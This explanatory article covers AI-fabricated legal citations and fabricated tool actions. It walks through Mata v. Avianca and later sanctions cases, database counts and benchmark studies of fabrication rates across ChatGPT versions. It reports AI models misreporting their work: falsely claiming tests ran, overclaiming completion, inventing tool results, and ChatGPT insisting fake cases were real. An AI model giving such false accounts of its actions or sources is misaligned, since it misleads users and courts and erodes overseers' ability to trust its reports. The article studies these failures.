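# Fabricated legal citations and fabricated tool actions in AI models

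## What are fabricated citations and fabricated tool actions?

A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist, or one that combines the name of one source with the reference number of another. A fabricated tool action is an AI model's claim that it ran a program, read a file, searched the web or finished a job when the record shows that it did not, or a tool result that the model made up. Both come from language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Invented court cases became notorious in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent court opinions. False reports of tool use drew attention later, once models could use tools, and OpenAI's o3 became a well-known example in 2025.

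### How a language model writes, and what its training rewards

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend only on the model's fixed numerical weights and its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own words so far. No step in this basic loop looks anything up. When the text so far reads "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S.", the number 483 gets a very high probability because the full citation appears in so many documents. After the name of an obscure state appeal, the probability may spread over dozens of page numbers, and the software still picks one.

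Developers set a model's weights in stages. The longest is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next in the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language. Pretraining therefore rewards resemblance to its sources, and it rewards truth only to the extent that those sources repeat it.

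Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. Raters will mark down a false footnote if they have the time and knowledge to check it, but otherwise they may well prefer the answer that has a footnote.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with an automated check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. The model's description of how it got the result doesn't affect the reward unless a check covers that too.

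Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. This working is called the chain of thought, and developers often hide it from the user. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that wrote no working answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its working, then settled on the coffee bean. The model generates the chain of thought token by token, in the same loop as the answer.

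### The anatomy of a case citation

American courts must follow earlier decisions on the same legal topic, a principle Georgetown Law Library calls stare decisis. Lawyers therefore argue largely by citing past cases, using a short formula. William & Mary Law School's *How to Find a Case with the Citation* explains the formula with *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). Brown and the Board are the parties. "U.S." stands for United States Reports, the official series of Supreme Court opinions; lawyers call any such series a reporter. The opinion begins on page 483 of volume 347, and the Court decided the case in 1954.

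A Supreme Court citation omits the court's name because the reporter identifies it. A lower-court citation usually names the court in the parentheses, as in *Curry v. State*, 228 S.W.3d 292 (Tex. App.—Waco 2007), an example from the University of Houston-Downtown. The Texas appeals court at Waco decided that case, and the decision is printed in the third series of the South Western Reporter.

Suffolk University's *Bluebook Guide for Law Students* gives the general pattern for a case citation as "Party Name v. Party Name, Volume Reporter Page (Court Year)". A writer can add the exact page that supports a point and a parenthetical phrase on what the court held. Suffolk's teaching examples show how easy it is to fill in the pattern convincingly. *Richard v. Phillip Augustus*, 24 U.S. 762 (1996) looks like a Supreme Court case, although the parties are evidently medieval kings of England and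 France, and other examples place the same pair in Massachusetts courts in 1872, 1965 and 1987. Only a reader who knows that reporter volumes are numbered chronologically could spot the error in the volume number. The series had reached volume 347 by 1954, so volume 24 cannot contain an opinion from 1996.

Each part of a legal citation accepts a narrow class of values, and legal writing repeats the format constantly, so a language model learns it easily. But nothing about the names Brown and Board of Education implies volume 347 or page 483. According to OpenAI, spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, and errors there disappear as models grow, but no pattern predicts an arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact such as a pet's birthday. The page number of a little-cited case is the same kind of fact.

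The same formula makes a false citation easy to catch. William & Mary Law School lists databases that find a case from its volume, reporter and page, including the free services CourtListener and Google Scholar and the subscription services Westlaw and Lexis. Many opinions also have parallel citations, which give their locations in several reporters. Georgetown Law Library cites one Supreme Court opinion as 265 U.S. 274, 68 L. Ed. 1016 and 44 S. Ct. 565. A citation that attached the name *Brown v. Board of Education* to 265 U.S. 274 would be fabricated even though the name and the location are both real, because they belong to different opinions.

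A misrepresented citation refers to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for. A lookup does not catch this error, so someone has to read the source. For example, if a brief on maritime insurance cited *Brown*, a ruling against racial segregation in public schools, the citation would pass every database check.

### One tool call, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. It can act because other software treats parts of that text as instructions. A tool call is a structured request in the model's text that outside software carries out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps and uses the weather in Paris as its example.

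1. The developer's application sends the model the user's question, along with a description of the available tools. Here there is one, get_weather, which takes a location.
2. The model responds with a tool call that names get_weather and gives Paris as the location.
3. The application runs the code. The model takes no part in this step.
4. The application sends a second request containing the question, the call and the tool's output, for instance a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius.
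5. The model generates a reply to the user, such as a sentence putting the temperature in Paris at 25 degrees, or it issues another call.

An agent is a model that repeats this cycle, calling tools and acting on the results until the task ends. The software that runs the cycle is called a harness or scaffolding, and the log of calls and results is called a trace. In OpenAI's format, each output includes the identifier of its call, so anyone with the trace can match outputs to calls afterward.

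The reply in the fifth step is ordinary generated text. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write the step as y = M(q, s, c, z), where the model M generates the reply y from the user's query q, the developer's standing instructions s, the call c and the returned data z. The returned data makes an accurate reply much more probable, but nothing in the equation forces y to agree with z. OpenAI offers developers a strict mode that makes the model's request follow a declared format, but it does not check the reply. Someone has to build a separate check that compares the reply with the trace.

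A model can report a tool result before any tool has run. By default, OpenAI's interface lets the model answer without calling a tool, and the model can then write a sentence that looks like a tool result. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found a harness that accepted any line marked as the final answer and did not halt the model after a tool request. When a model wrote the request and the final answer together, the software took the answer and never ran the tool. Gurram tested thirteen agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs reported tool results although no tool had run. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the rates are partly due to the harness. Software that ran the requested tool before accepting an answer would prevent false reports that arise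 this way.

The tool may also run but return an unusable result. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a bank balance query for which the tool returns the status "ok" and the value #Zx!!. They sort the possible replies into four classes. An honest report gives no balance and explains that the result was unreadable. An unfaithful refusal also gives no balance, but it offers a false reason, such as that the model cannot access account balances, when the tool exists to do that. A hedged reply passes on the garbled value with a warning. A fabrication states a balance without a warning, either an invented figure such as $4,182.30 or the garbled string itself.

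In longer jobs, an agent's summary can be false even if every tool call succeeded. For example, an agent asked to review a whole folder might open only some of the files and then report that it reviewed them all. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call this overclaiming, which means that the final response claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. Their test does not measure the quality of the delivered work or require a guess about intent.

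### An invented case beside an invented code run

Both examples below are fictitious. No model produced them, and the parties, numbers and holding exist only for illustration.

| | Invented case | Invented code run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A user asks for an appeals court decision on a trucking company's liability for late delivery. | A user asks an agent to fix a date function and run the tests. |
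| Model's text | *Harlow v. Pennick Freight Lines*, 412 F.3d 877 (7th Cir. 2005), held that a carrier who knows of a deadline must pay for losses from a late delivery. | I fixed the function and ran the full test suite. All 212 tests passed in 14.3 seconds. |
| Record | No court decided such a case. | The trace has one call that read the file and one that edited it. No call ran a test. |
| Where to check | Any case-law database | The trace |

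A test report is nearly as formulaic as a citation, with a count, a verdict and a duration. The substance in both columns could turn out to be right. A real court may have held carriers liable in this way, and the 212 tests might pass if somebody ran them. Each text is still a fabrication because it presents a nonexistent record of a decision or a test run as real.

Showing that the case is fabricated requires an outside source, because nothing in the model's context listed the Seventh Circuit's decisions. The coding agent's context already contained its whole trace when the model generated the sentence, so the model could have seen that it had made no test call.

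### What the terms cover

Fabrication is specific content, such as a case, a quotation, a number or an action, that a model presents as fact or record when it has no source for it. The term applies whether or not the fabrication is intentional. Sethi and colleagues use it slightly more broadly, and also count a model's repeating #Zx!! as the balance, even though the string came from the tool.

Hallucination is the usual name for false content that a model states as fact, but definitions vary. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", while the glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines them as inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as factual. Both definitions cover an invented test run as well as an invented legal case. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) extends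 the term to fictitious or erroneous operations at any stage of an agent's work, including reasoning, execution and communication with other agents.

Smyth and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly. They judge a hallucination against the model's input or against knowledge of the world, and an overclaim against the agent's own tool records, so the false test report is not a hallucination under their definition. *StateMirror* (2026) uses a similar term, "hallucinated tool calls", for requests that failed when executed or that the harness rejected, and it counts 9,595 of them in a corpus of 80,036 recorded coding runs. An agent can make such a call and report the failure accurately, so that count does not measure false reports.

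Bengio and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, mentions no goal and applies the word whenever the user-facing response misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The trace alone is enough to show that the invented test run is deceptive in OpenAI's sense. The invented case would qualify only if the chain of thought contradicted the answer, for instance by treating the citation as a guess. OpenAI also mixes deception with hallucination, since the card's section on deception describes earlier models that would "hallucinate information when the tool was unreliable". An author's choice of word can therefore prejudge the disputed question of whether invented sources and invented actions are one kind of failure.

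Abstention, the honest alternative in both settings, means declining to answer, or stating that the answer is unknown or that the task could not be done. For the freight question, the model would abstain by answering that it has no case to offer, and for the date function, by reporting that the tests have not run.

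## How did invented cases reach the courts, and why do they keep coming?

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York state court in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca moved the suit to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy of the airline had tolled, or paused, the time limit. The trial judge, P. Kevin Castel, described step by step in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) how they tried to support that argument.

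Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practiced in state court, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT, but he had heard about it from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT did so without citing any cases, so Schwartz asked for some, typing "Provide case law in support", then "show me specific holdings", then "show me more cases". He worded each request as if such decisions existed, and ChatGPT generated names, citations and excerpts to match. Schwartz quoted from the excerpts in a brief without having the full text of any of the invented decisions.

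Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, under penalty of perjury, on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years. He read the text for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven by name. Schwartz still did not withdraw the citations. At some point he searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must be "finding that case somewhere" and that the decision might be unpublished or hard to access. The judge could not find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. On April 25 the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated and said these might be incomplete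 because they were "only what is made available by online database".

The invented opinions resemble judicial writing, but their contents are incoherent. *Varghese* names three real federal appeals judges as its panel. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a suit by Anish Varghese after an airline denied him boarding in Bangkok. The plaintiff files for one type of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. Its docket number and Federal Reporter citation belong to two unrelated cases. Another filed opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as precedent.

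*Varghese* also cites other cases, with several kinds of error. *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* does not exist, and the page given for it belongs to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision, but ChatGPT gave the wrong court, year and reporter for it. *Begier v. I.R.S.* is real and correctly cited, but it does not discuss the point *Varghese* cites it for.

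Schwartz's phone screenshots show that he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw, on LexisNexis and in the Federal Reporter. Nothing in Castel's findings suggests that ChatGPT had consulted any of these. It generated the assurances in the same way as the citations, so they were no further evidence that the cases existed.

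Schwartz gave two accounts of his questions to ChatGPT. In May he implied that the answers had misled him. In June he swore that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answers had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT wrote without regard for truth. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

Rule 11 of the federal civil rules makes anyone who signs a court paper vouch, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. When a judge raises a violation on his own initiative, as Castel did, a penalty requires bad faith, not just sloppy research. Castel found that Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* and had kept silent about it. Schwartz had also sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, when he had done essentially no other research. LoDuca had sworn to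 statements he knew nothing about, and he had obtained extra time by claiming to be on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He did not order an apology, because he thought a forced apology would not be sincere. He saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April.

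*Mata* was the first famous case, but courts had already decided others. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, includes an Australian criminal appeal decided six weeks before Castel's opinion and a Maine suit decided eight days before it. In both, the invented authorities came from a pro se litigant, a person who appears in court without a lawyer.

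### What later courts added

In January 2024, the federal appeals court in New York quoted Castel's statement in *Park v. Kim* that relying on fake opinions is "an abuse of the adversary system". Because the lawyer had failed to check whether her argument was valid, the court also referred her to its grievance panel, which put her professional standing at issue.

In December 2025, a Mississippi federal court went further in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*. It removed the lawyers from the case, imposed a monetary sanction and required an audit of all their past filings. According to Charlotin, whose list names Grok as the tool, the filing contained invented case law and misrepresented real case law. The court had found five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, even though the attorneys had attended training.

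The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sanctioned a lawyer in February 2026 over a brief in which every cited case existed. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* listed 16 invented quotations and five serious misstatements of law or fact. The brief attributed sentences to Supreme Court opinions that do not contain them. It described *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanctions award, though the decision affirmed one. It also contained an invented quotation from the opposing party's brief and a false statement that the other side had never served a particular motion.

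The appeal was over sanctions that a district court had imposed on a lawyer after finding that he had not investigated his client's claims before suing. The Fifth Circuit vacated the sanctions in January 2026, partly because he needed a greater opportunity to defend his investigation. His colleague Heather Hersh had signed the brief. When the court asked her to explain, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the summaries of her cited cases on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations. Hersh acknowledged using AI only when they asked her directly, and said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her, fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

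Other lawyers have blamed someone else or concealed the problem. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, collected several of the court orders. In Colorado in 2023, a lawyer noticed the invented cases before a hearing, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law they had supported. The judge called this a coverup, and the penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, the largest figure for an American lawyer in Charlotin's data. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the federal appeals court for the western states fined at least two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. The court said they might have received a lighter penalty if their motion to correct the brief had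 included a disclosure and an apology.

Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 sanctions cases for the news site Ars Technica. Many of the judges wrote that the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty was to admit the use of AI. They were mostly addressing lawyers who had not been candid, so their remarks are weaker evidence of how much candor helps in practice. The remarks do show that judges object most to lawyers misrepresenting their use of AI. Few judges have punished AI use itself, and the heavier penalties tend to follow a false account of it.

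### When the invention comes from the court's side

Courts rely on both sides to challenge each other's citations, but that protection weakens when an invented case comes through an official. In a Georgia divorce dispute, the husband's lawyer drafted the order, a common practice in busy courts, and the judge signed it. The order appeared to rest on invented cases, and a state appeals court vacated it in 2025. The vacated order was apparently the first known ruling in favor of a party who seemed to have relied on AI-generated citations, according to the Ars Technica report *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. In *Payne v. State*, a 2026 Georgia criminal case, invented cases from a prosecutor also reached a judge's order.

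In an English case in April 2026, Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Her internal written record of the decision relied three times on a precedent called *R v J* that does not exist. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the CPS disclosed the record only in October, after which the boy's lawyers found the error. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search, which would mean that Dhillon need not have opened a chatbot.

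The High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that the CPS had cited a fictitious authority before.

Court filings can contain invented facts as well as invented cases. A murder appeal in New Mexico in September 2026 involved four invented witnesses. A case-law database can't detect invented witnesses, so someone has to check the trial record.

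Invented cases can also spread from one real document to another. Lawyers defending Schwartz's firm in *Mata* accidentally listed three of the fake decisions in their own table of authorities, then corrected the mistake themselves. Castel's opinion names the fake cases, with their citations, to explain what was wrong with them. Legal databases therefore need a way to mark cases that appear in genuine opinions but were never decided. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis now flag them.

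### How many cases there are

Charlotin started his database in April 2025, when he noticed while teaching that there was little data on the subject. It listed 116 cases from 12 countries on May 25, 2025, according to a blog post also called *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). The total reached 712 in December 2025 and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) put it at 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. The newest figure, 2,334, comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an ABA Journal profile of November 23.

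An entry requires a court decision that discusses AI use more than in passing. Normally the court must also have found or implied that a party relied on invented or otherwise false AI output. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. A lawsuit stays out if nobody spots the fake case, or if the opposing lawyer spots it and the parties settle. An entry doesn't necessarily mean that the court sanctioned anyone. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill found only 116 marked as having led to a professional sanction, and some of the rest record a warning or an order to explain.

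A growing list can reflect better searching as well as more errors. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. None of this existed in 2023 or 2024, when his American entries show only 4 and 14 cases involving lawyers. He considers his American coverage particularly strong because court records there are easier to get, so the American share of the total partly reflects access to records. Still, better searching probably doesn't explain all of the jump to 207 lawyer cases in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

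The rise has since stopped. Charlotin counts 462 cases with rulings in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had counted 117 for the fourth, roughly half the third quarter's daily pace. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, a claim the next section discusses.

Part of the fall will probably disappear as Charlotin catches up. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, yet the whole database held only 712 in December 2025. The other 232 can hardly all date from the last weeks of that month, so he must have found many of them late. More decisions from the autumn of 2026 should surface in the same way. But the decline began in the second quarter, and it would take a very large number of late finds to reverse it. Elrod wrote in February, during what is now the highest quarter on record,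 that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

Whether 2,334 is a large number depends on the comparison. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in about 41,000. Clio concedes that the true number is almost certainly higher, since nobody catches every false citation. The 40 million also includes many suits that end without anyone arguing from precedent, which lowers the rate. A fairer rate would count only briefs that cite case law and that someone wrote with AI, but no one has that number. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". But a Florida appeals court that referred a lawyer to the bar in December 2025 wrote, in a decision Charlotin excerpts, that the problem was arising "more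 and more frequently".

The British counts are smaller and use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 cases in October 2026, including suspected ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments for England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, so its total covers more than invented citations. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. In another, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling attributed to a real senior judge.

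### Which errors the filings contain

Invented case law was the most common problem in Charlotin's entries up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. By October 2026, according to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. One case can fall into several categories. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records ten items of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresentation.

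Elrod wrote that the problem now "often manifests" as false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) also writes that these errors are harder to discover. If they are right, the database will undercount these errors more than nonexistent cases, which anyone can detect by looking them up. A decline in reported cases could then come partly from errors that courts and opponents miss, though the counts don't show how large that part is.

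### Who files them, and why nobody checks

Most of the filers are not lawyers. In Vaquill's count of October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%, came from pro se litigants and 587 from lawyers. The other 20 or so named only experts, judges, prosecutors or others. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* had found 160 pro se cases and 114 with lawyers in the same database. The split stayed nearly the same while the number of cases grew more than fivefold. The Guardian reported that most of the errors in Britain also came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*).

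Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, also looked up the lawyers' firms. Of the 129 firms or offices involved, half were one-person practices and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Only two had more than a thousand. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how careless their lawyers are compared with those at large firms. Pfefferkorn's explanation is that lawyers in small practices are short of time and staff, which makes AI tools appealing. Schwartz's case fits this, since he turned to ChatGPT after his firm's subscription didn't meet his needs.

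ChatGPT accounted for 18 of the 34 lawyer cases that named a tool. Products sold specifically to lawyers, including Westlaw's and Lexis's, also appear in the list. In most cases the court never learned which tool the lawyer had used, so these figures are weak evidence of which is riskiest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise found that chatbots were the usual source for both kinds of filers.

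Looking up a citation is free and takes a minute, yet people still skip the check. In 2023 Willison hoped that news of *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the mistake, and two years later he called that naive. One reason the check gets skipped is that the person who signs a filing or order often did not write it, so each person involved can assume that someone else has looked. LoDuca trusted a colleague of twenty-five years, and the Georgia judge trusted the winning side's draft. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers who struggle with how far to trust co-counsel, junior lawyers and support staff.

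Knowing how to check does not always help either. Schwartz knew of free websites that would display a decision from its citation, but when he typed in *Varghese*, he found nothing. He testified that he believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases", so the empty result suggested to him that the case was hard to get. Castel doubted that he had believed this for as long as he claimed. But his initial belief is plausible for early 2023, when a lawyer could reasonably have never used a research tool that made up its results. Older research tools failed by returning too little, and lawyers learned to search elsewhere.

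Ignorance is a weaker excuse in 2026, and Elrod wrote that it is "certainly no longer" one. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge had already found that Hersh acted recklessly in a similar case, and her firm had sworn that it was reinforcing its standards of diligence and candor. The Mississippi lawyers had attended training. For lawyers like these, the obstacle seems to be the work of checking. Someone has to compare each quotation with the full opinion, and a brief may contain dozens. Checking them all uses up much of the time that AI saved.

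Many pro se litigants cannot afford a lawyer, and Pfefferkorn argues that it is no wonder they turn to free or cheap AI tools. They may not know that a citation has to lead to a real decision that supports the point, or how to read that decision when they find it. They have the same duty under Rule 11 as lawyers, and courts have sometimes made them pay, as when a Mississippi court charged one the costs Amazon had incurred in responding to fabricated citations. More often the response is mild. In a run of Charlotin's entries from December 2025, three pro se litigants received a warning, an admonishment and an order to explain, while the lawyer was referred to the bar. No licensing body oversees pro se litigants, and many will only ever bring one case, so a judge's warning comes too late to improve their filing.

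## Do newer models invent fewer citations?

Charlotin's list has grown about twentyfold since May 2025, but that doesn't mean models now fabricate more often. The number of filings with fabricated citations depends on how many filings people draft with AI, what share of those drafts contain a fabricated citation, and how often somebody catches the error before filing. The table below uses made-up numbers to show how these factors combine.

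| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of drafts with a fabricated citation | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those that nobody corrects before filing | 20% | 20% |
| Tainted filings | 100 | 400 |

In this example, the model's drafts are five times less likely to contain a fabrication, but use has grown twentyfold, so courts receive four times as many filings that contain one. Researchers have to give models a fixed set of tasks and check the output to measure the fabrication rate itself.

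### The first large test

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose models from 2023 on questions about American court cases. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the tasks ranged from naming an opinion's author to judging whether two cases were in tension, and GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 each received more than 200,000 queries. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports over 800,000 queries in total and hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2. The rates also varied with the task's difficulty, the court's level and location, the year of the decision and the case's prominence.

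These figures measure how often models gave false answers about real cases, not how often they invented cases. A model that named the wrong judge counted as hallucinating even though it had not fabricated a citation. The figures also show little about progress, although LLRX takes the ordering as a sign that newer models do better. Llama 2 did worst, and Meta released it four months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

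The true rates were probably even higher. For some tasks the researchers had no answer key, so they asked the model twice and counted a hallucination when its two answers conflicted. That method misses any falsehood the model repeats. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 300 of the answers in which a model had stated what a case held and looked up the cases in Westlaw. Only 42 of the answers were right, though the original method had passed 115.

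### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether newer models invent fewer cases. They collected real filings that contained AI fabrications and worked backward to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request to write an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman should have to pay court fees. The prompt lists her finances in numbered points.

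The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free ChatGPT users, so the sequence reflects what a person without a lawyer would probably have used between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted only nonexistent cases and mismatches between a case's name and its reporter reference.

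GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. GPT-5.1's rate was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, but about five times that of the best GPT-4o release.

Some of that later rise may be an artifact. The 8,000 citations came from eight models, or about a thousand each, so the 1.23% probably represents about a dozen invented cases. The increase also looks larger because the comparison is with the lowest of several earlier results, which was probably low partly by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the researchers resampled their data and found that a difference that large would be very improbable by chance (p = 0.001).

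The newer models also cited more cases per document, and generally less famous ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. A lesser-known case may suit the argument better, but it takes longer to check. Obscurity doesn't explain GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate, though, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and invented the fewest. The researchers also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, which would give courts more fabricated citations even if the fabrication rate stayed the same.

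The test doesn't count misrepresented citations, so the researchers call their rates a lower bound. It stops at GPT-5.1 and covers no model that users had to pay for. The description of the experiment doesn't mention web search, so the rates are weak evidence about models that look cases up. The paper concludes that the trends "will not self-correct as models improve", but the data better support the narrower claim in the researchers' own summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that rates are probably not improving in free or low-cost models.

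The choice of prompts could raise or lower the rates. All 92 come from filings in which AI had already fabricated something, so they may be harder than ordinary drafting. But they are also tidy, which may make them easier. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks measure the best case, because someone with legal training has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. A pro se litigant may bury the key fact in a long story, leave it out, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. In Lou and Shin's small experiment, models did worse on law exam questions rewritten in this way, but the experiment did not measure invented citations.

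### The odds for a ten-citation brief

One fabricated case is enough to get a lawyer sanctioned, so the rate per citation understates the risk to a whole brief. If a model fabricates each citation independently with probability p, a brief with n citations contains at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the three rates from the ChatGPT experiment.

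| Model | Rate per citation | Ten citations | Twenty citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best release | 1.23% | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% | over 99% |

The last column shows why longer lists of citations matter. If a model halves its fabrication rate but doubles its citations, the risk to each brief stays almost the same.

Real errors are probably not independent, because some subjects are harder than others. Suppose half of all briefs concern well-documented law, where the model never fabricates citations, and half concern obscure law, where it fabricates 13.14% of them. The average rate is still 6.57%, but 38% of ten-citation briefs would contain a fabrication instead of 49%, and each affected brief would contain more fabrications on average.

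Errors can also recur within a conversation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) held three-turn conversations with a range of models and found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came back later. If every brief's citations were either all real or all invented, only 6.57% of briefs would contain invented ones. The figures in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The *Mata* brief, with its seven untraceable cases, fits the idea that invented citations cluster in the same brief.

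### Academic references, and the trouble with matching

In a 2023 study described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references, and GPT-4 made up 18%.

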